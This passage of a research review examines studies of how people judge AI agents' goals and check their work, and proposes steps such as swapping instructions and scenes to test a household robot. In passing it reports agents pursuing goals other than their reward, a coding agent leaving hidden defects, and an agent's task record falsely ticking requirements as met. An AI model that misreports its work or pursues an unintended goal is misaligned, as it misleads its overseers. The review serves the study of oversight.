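Towers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the reward the agent had trained on, but an agent may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. Their agents had fairly short training and sometimes made moves that a person would consider poor for their goal, so some answers scored as wrong may have described the agent's behaviour quite well. This cannot fully account for the saliency map result, because people who saw videos identified the same agents' goals 53% of the time. The agents must therefore have differed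 enough for people to tell them apart when given a better explanation.

Four questions per explanation is also too few to say much about any one person. The researchers checked that participants understood the task and each kind of explanation, but did not check their attention afterwards. Some participants said they found the survey or the explanations confusing. Careless answers would push accuracy towards 25%, but the same people saw the videos and the maps in random order in one session of about 14 minutes, so carelessness alone would not explain why they did so much better with the videos.

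A more serious gap is that every participant saw an explanation before answering. People might have been just as confident after looking at the bare game screen, so the survey cannot show that saliency maps made them more confident. Participants also saw no instructions for the agent, so the survey measures whether people are overconfident about an agent's goal, but not whether an instruction label would make them more so.

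Participants in this survey also saw the right answer in a list of four, whereas someone judging a real robot has to think of the possible goals first.

### Goals that observers supply themselves

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. They did not give participants a list of goals to choose from. The researchers cite reaching the exit "as safely as possible" as an example of a goal that was not part of the reward.

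They treat this as people projecting their own idea of the task onto the agent. But that idea is not clearly wrong as a description of the agent's behaviour. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent that reliably reaches the exit must also avoid the holes. Telling the two goals apart would require a lake where the safest route does not earn the most reward.

In a second study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot learn to collect dirt without breaking vases, and a robot arm learn to push a box across a table. A story presented the box as medication for a patient, but the arm earned reward for moving it closer to a target, with a large bonus for getting it there. One participant still wrote that the arm's goal was to "safely place it across the table for the patient".

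Before watching, participants read a briefing on each robot's objectives and rewards. The briefing probably influenced what they wrote, since they could not have learned from the arm's movement that the box held medication. But Hilpert and colleagues had no group that watched without the briefing, so they could not measure its effect. They also asked "What goals/knowledge do you think the robot has in this video?", which assumes that it has some, although some participants replied that the robot did not seem to have a goal.

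People judged the robots' progress well. They thought the cleaning robot was learning faster early on and the arm was learning faster later, which matched the rewards the two robots were earning. But the participants knew what each robot was supposed to achieve, so this doesn't show that they could have worked out the goal unaided. Their statements about goals were not scored, and they were not asked how confident they were.

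### When a program states the goal

A goal recogniser is a program that watches an agent and infers its goal, much as an inverse planner does. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, developed a way to explain such a program's conclusions. It calculates how strongly each observed action o favours one goal g over another goal g′:

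woe(g/g′ : o) = log [P(o | g) / P(o | g′)]

This "weight of evidence" is the logarithm of the factor by which the action multiplies the odds of g against g′, so actions that strongly favor g have a high weight. To explain why it predicted g, the program cites the action with the highest weight. To explain why it rejected g′, it cites the action with the lowest weight and adds what the agent would have done at that point if its goal were g′. For example, the explanation might be that the agent moved up but would have moved right if it had been heading for the other destination. This contrast can mislead, because moving right may also begin a longer route to the predicted goal.

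Alshehri and colleagues tested the explanations with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to storage places. Participants watched six unfinished attempts and predicted where the boxes would go, with a bonus for each correct answer. All of them saw the program's prediction, and about half also saw its explanation. Among the 65 people who gave valid responses, those who saw explanations predicted the goal significantly better (p = 0.03). They also rated the program as more reliable and safer. They did not clearly rate it as more predictable or have more confidence in it.

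Explanations can thus help people identify a goal, at least when they point out the behaviour that best reveals it. But the study reports a single score and does not separate cases where the program was right from cases where it was wrong. People may have improved partly because the explanation persuaded them to accept the program's answer.

A larger study, with 280 valid responses, helps to separate these effects. Participants saw a ship's track and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three ports. One group saw only the track, and a second also saw the program's prediction. A third also saw the evidence for the prediction, and a fourth saw the evidence together with what the ship would have done if it had been going elsewhere. The researchers used the Brier score to measure the accuracy of the ratings.

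People who saw the prediction without an explanation did worse than people who saw only the track (p = 0.002). This is probably the closest test of an instruction label in these studies, because it compares the same behaviour with and without a stated goal that may be wrong. But the stated goal differed from an instruction in important ways, since it came from a program that participants knew as a "decision aid" and was a guess about the ship's goal, not a request. A worse Brier score also does not by itself show overconfidence. Still, the result suggests that a stated goal can make people's judgements worse even when they can also see the behaviour.

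Adding only the evidence to the prediction made people accept the program's wrong predictions more often. Also adding what the ship would otherwise have done reduced this, and people with the full explanation judged the destination much better than people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.001). Their advantage over people who had no help from the program could be due to chance (p = 0.1), so the full explanation may have done little more than undo the harm from showing the prediction alone.

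Participants were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of explanation, although one led them to accept more wrong predictions. Both slowed participants down, and neither helped them decide whether the Coast Guard should intercept the ship, a harder judgement that required combining several signs of illegal activity.

An explanation can also warn people that the program may be wrong. *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a study with 141 valid responses. Participants saw what three planetary rovers had done so far and rated how likely each of six missions was, from 1 to 7. Two of the six missions were correct. The program named two as the most likely, and sometimes one or both were wrong. Its critiques pointed out actions that did not fit the missions it had named, and mentioned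 other missions that fitted every action.

When the program was right, people who read critiques raised their average rating of the correct missions from 5.1 to 5.6. When it was wrong on both missions, and people most needed the critiques, the average stayed at 4.2. The critiques also did not significantly change how likely people thought the wrong missions were. Yet people who saw critiques beside ordinary explanations rated the critiques as better for judging when to trust the program. da Silva Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques may have been too mild, or the participants not engaged enough. Viewers could likewise approve of a caption's note that the robot may not be following its instruction, and then ignore it.

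### Explaining why an agent failed

The largest benefit comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a simulated kitchen with unusual ingredients, such as lava. They then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently, and asked 70 people a different question: what had gone wrong?

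Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt. Thirty-seven people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing how the kitchen should have looked for the agent to take the right action. The pictures came from a world model, a network that learns how actions change the agent's surroundings. The researchers trained theirs to work backwards from a desired result and reconstruct the situation that should have come before it.

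Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. They identified the cause 65% of the time with the pictures and 27% of the time without them. They did not take longer with the pictures, and they found the task less demanding.

These pictures suited the question unusually well because people could compare the kitchen they saw with the one the agent needed. If an arm closed on empty space, a similar picture might show a bottle there, and a viewer would see at once that the arm had failed because the bottle was missing. The viewer would not learn whether the arm had been trying to fetch the bottle or only repeating a movement that usually ended at that spot. Participants in the coffee study already knew the task, so they did not have to infer a goal.

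People who saw the pictures also reported more trust, although every video showed the agent struggling and the researchers had deliberately trained the agents to cope with only one fixed kitchen. At least one statement in the questionnaire referred to "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the explanations rather than the agent. Singh and colleagues did not ask how confident people were in each diagnosis. Confidence ratings would have been most informative when the missing object was not essential to the recipe, because only 27% of people found the cause in that case, even with the pictures.

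## Checks an overseer can run before taking the instruction for the goal

In most of these studies, people had to judge an agent from what the researchers chose to show them. An overseer who can operate the robot can choose what to see next, which allows much better tests.

Suppose someone has to decide whether a household robot may tidy a kitchen unattended. They tell it to "put the red mug in the sink" and film what happens. The red mug is beside the kettle, a blue mug is beside the toaster, and the robot puts the red mug in the sink. The five steps below test whether the robot was pursuing the goal it was given. The robot's results are invented, but they resemble what researchers have found with real policies.

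### Step 1: judge the behaviour with the instruction hidden

The overseer shows the film to a colleague who doesn't know the instruction, and asks what the robot might be trying to do and how probable each answer is. The colleague might give 0.5 to "put the red mug in the sink", 0.3 to "clear the space beside the kettle" and 0.2 to "put all the mugs in the sink". The overseer, who knows the instruction, gives the first answer 0.95. Both people saw the same movement, so much of the gap probably comes from the instruction. Comparing several viewers who know the instruction with several who don't would make this clearer, since any two people may disagree.

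The gap is justified if the overseer has good evidence that this robot does what people tell it, but not if the only evidence is more films like this one. The colleague's answers are also useful because they may include explanations the overseer had not thought of.

This step takes a few minutes and a second person who hasn't seen the instruction, since the overseer cannot forget it. It fails when the scene itself suggests the task. Most people would guess that a mug near a sink is going to be washed, so viewers may agree whether or not they saw the instruction, and all be wrong.

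In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend that every study of explanations make a similar comparison by including a group that sees none, to check whether people are guessing or already lean towards certain answers. The Ms. Pac-Man survey had no such group.

### Step 2: change the instruction and leave the scene alone

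After a robot follows the instruction "put the red mug in the sink", the overseer puts the mugs back and says "put the blue mug in the sink". If the robot now takes the blue mug, its behaviour depends on the words. The overseer can test the destination separately by saying "put the red mug on the shelf", because a robot might respond to the colour and ignore "shelf" if every mug in its training went to the sink.

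An overseer can easily try an empty instruction or a contradictory one, such as "leave the red mug where it is", but the robot's response is harder to interpret, as the earlier tests on robot policies showed. The best swap is therefore between the instructions for two tasks the overseer has already seen the robot do.

Each trial takes a minute or two, but the overseer needs the robot itself, not just a film of it. A handful of swapped trials can reveal more than hundreds of ordinary successes, as the odds calculation showed. In the example, the robot puts the blue mug in the sink in four out of five trials.

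### Step 3: make rival goals call for different actions

Those four successes rule out a robot that always takes the red mug. But the robot may have learned a separate movement for each familiar sentence, so that "red mug" sends its arm to the kettle and "blue mug" sends it to the toaster. The overseer can find out by exchanging the mugs:

| Test | Finds the named mug | Always takes the red mug | Goes to the place it links with the words |
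|---|---|---|---|
| Usual places, "red mug" | Red | Red | Red |
| Usual places, "blue mug" | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Mugs exchanged, "red mug" | Red | Red | Blue |

When the mugs are swapped, the robot takes the blue mug in four out of five trials. It uses its instruction to choose a place. An overseer who only changed the words of the instruction would have missed this.

Another test is to put the red mug in the sink before giving the instruction. A robot pursuing the instructed goal then has nothing to do, while one repeating a movement will still reach towards the kettle. Only the reach is informative, because a robot that stays still may have failed to start.

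People who supervise AI agents often check the work without running a test that could expose a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

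Participants checked further in 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, but fixed only 28 of the defects. In 23 cases, they checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and they recognised it in 30 of those.

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example might have missed it, as might a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. Exchanging the mugs is like adding the refund, whereas repeating the original mug task only reruns the example.

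Such tests take time to devise. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The method fails if the overseer never thinks of the right rival goal, or if a change makes the task too hard for the robot. People can also misread a good test, as participants did in five of the 35 cases.

### Step 4: write down a prediction and score it

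Before each trial, the overseer writes down a prediction, such as "the named mug will be in the sink within two minutes", and how probable they think it is. If the robot then moves the wrong mug, this makes it harder to explain the mistake away as a clumsy attempt to move the right one. Anyone can also check the prediction by looking in the sink, even though the goal a trained robot pursues can't be known for certain.

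Suppose the overseer wrote 0.9 for all ten trials above:

| Change | Named mug in the sink | Confidence minus accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction swapped | 4 of 5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Mugs exchanged | 1 of 5 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Predicting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. The overseer was roughly right about how the robot responds to words but badly overconfident about whether it can find a mug that has moved.

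Writing predictions down takes almost no effort, but an overseer can score well by predicting only ordinary successes. Gyevnar and Towers see the same weakness in asking people to predict an agent's next action, which is easy to check but may also be easy to guess. They would judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them, and they list other tasks that could measure this. One is to pick the agent's goal from a list. To know the right answers, researchers have to train several agents with different rewards, which an overseer with one robot cannot do. Another is to say what would have to change in the scene for the agent to act differently, which is close to what the mug tests require. Their paper proposes these measures but does not test how well they work.

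They also recommend comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. When Dissanayake and colleagues did so, they found that participants had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions in which they left a hidden defect. This doesn't prove that participants were overconfident in general, because only a third of the tasks had hidden defects. If they got nearly all the other tasks right, about 80% of their solutions were correct, which seems to fit a rating of 4. But they were almost as confident in their bad solutions as in their good ones. In the first round of three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they had not.

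After that round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks only fell from 4.17 to 4.09. So feedback may improve people's checking without making their confidence a better guide to when they are wrong.

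### Step 5: treat a saliency map or a stated reason as a hypothesis

If a saliency map highlights the red mug, the overseer might suppose that the robot is tracking the mug. If so, the robot should still find it after the mugs change places, but it mostly failed to.

Some robots also state their reasons. Suppose this one displays the message "The red mug is dirty, so I am taking it to the sink". The overseer can repeat the instruction with a clean red mug. If the robot does the same thing and displays the same message, the dirt probably made no difference.

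This step needs only a few extra trials. Its main weakness is that the overseer may test only what the explanation mentions. A false explanation may also happen to predict the agent's behaviour correctly in the scenes tested.

Studies of language-model agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, suggest that people seldom doubt a tidy explanation. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant, built on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, for six everyday tasks such as booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan for each task, and participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. Three of the six plans were faulty. The published figures imply that, among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the faulty plans, and the same share trusted the good ones.

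A faulty plan sometimes still led to a good result. When the assistant worked alone, it carried out one of the faulty plans correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted that plan were often right about the outcome. Trust was most clearly unwarranted for a request to make two currency transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always failed unless someone edited the plan. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit this plan trusted it. In the group that took no part in planning or execution, 52% still trusted the assistant at the execution stage.

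He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clarity and logical organisation misled people. That is a reasonable explanation, but every participant saw a plan, so the study cannot show that the plans raised trust. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust better calibrated.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about confidence, from a study of people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was false.

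Twelve people each judged four results with the ordinary interface and four with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. What changed was their confidence, which they rated from 1 to 7:

| Interface | Confidence when accepting a right result | Confidence when accepting a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.05 | 3.64 |
| With requirements and ticks | 4.71 | 4.82 |

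People using the ordinary interface were less sure of the wrong results they accepted than of the right ones, but this useful difference disappeared with the new interface. The study is small, and the rise in confidence in wrong results is only just distinguishable from chance. The new interface also helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

### Whether testing an agent helps people understand it

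*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that lets people search recorded clips of an agent's behaviour. Users choose conditions from menus, such as the lane in which a simulated car starts, and the program finds clips that match. In one study, a car drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car just below it on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken an AI course had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips that another program had selected for importance and variety.

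Everyone first saw two examples of the fault and proposed possible triggers, then used their system to test them.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Fixed clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first hypotheses | 2 | 4 |
| Revised their hypotheses | 6 | 1 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Adjusted confidence justifiably | 6 | 4 |

People who watched the fixed clips began with better hypotheses, perhaps partly because they proposed more of them, but three people in this group later replaced the correct trigger with a broader one. Those who could ask questions moved towards the right answer. The groups are far too small to show that ASQ-IT caused this.

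The study provides no evidence that ASQ-IT improved calibration more than the fixed clips did. Amitai and colleagues themselves judged which changes in confidence were justified, and they counted similar shares in both groups, six of eight with ASQ-IT and four of five with the fixed clips. ASQ-IT users who became less confident had usually seen evidence against their ideas, while viewers of the fixed clips lost confidence because they could not find the clips they needed. One of these viewers said that even 100 more videos would not help, "because I need to refute". One ASQ-IT user grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

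In the most instructive session, a participant suspected that the trigger was the car being above another car in the second lane, or perhaps in any lane. The participant looked for clips of the first situation to reproduce the fault, then for clips of the car above another in different lanes to see whether the fault disappeared. The participant also considered and rejected the second lane alone as the trigger, and ended with the right answer and a confidence rating that had risen from 5 to 6 out of 7.

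Unlike testing a robot, searching recordings can select clips by their outcome. A search for clips in which the red mug ends up in the sink will return only successes, so an overseer should specify how a clip starts and leave its ending open. A search also can't find a scene that never took place, such as one with the mugs exchanged. Searching takes time too, and the sessions in this study lasted 45 minutes on average.

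### Objections to the procedure

A few trials cover very few situations. If the robot had passed five trials in a row, its true failure rate in such trials could still be as high as 45%, using a 95% confidence limit. It would take about 30 passes in a row to bring that limit below 10%, and about 300 to bring it to 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to kitchens and instructions like those tested. Failures can be much more informative than passes. If the robot repeatedly and competently puts the wrong mug in the sink, the overseer has learned something important from a handful of trials.

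Another objection is that a successful swap shows that the robot's behavior depends on the words, not that the robot has a stable goal. The mug example supports this objection, and exchanging the mugs only partly solves the problem. The car in the ASQ-IT study would have passed tests in the other lanes, however many were run. An overseer can therefore say only that the robot pursues the instructed goal across the changes they have tried, and should try the changes most likely to occur when nobody is watching.

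For low-stakes tasks, it may be enough that the robot usually succeeds. A participant in the coding study said the tasks felt unimportant and did not deserve much effort, which is a sensible reason to give them less attention. Intervening can also make results worse. In the plan-then-execute study, the assistant set an alarm correctly about 92% of the time when people left its correct plan alone, and about 78% of the time when they could edit it.

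An overseer has reason to decide in advance when to run the checks, rather than wait for something to go wrong, because people's vigilance after a failure may not last. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came in between. The effect is uncertain because only six people contributed to the second figure.

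A success rate is also a good guide only while conditions stay the same. If the worst the robot can do is put a blue mug in the sink, nobody needs to know why it usually picks the red one. The reason matters more if the robot will take whatever is beside the kettle and someone has left a phone there.
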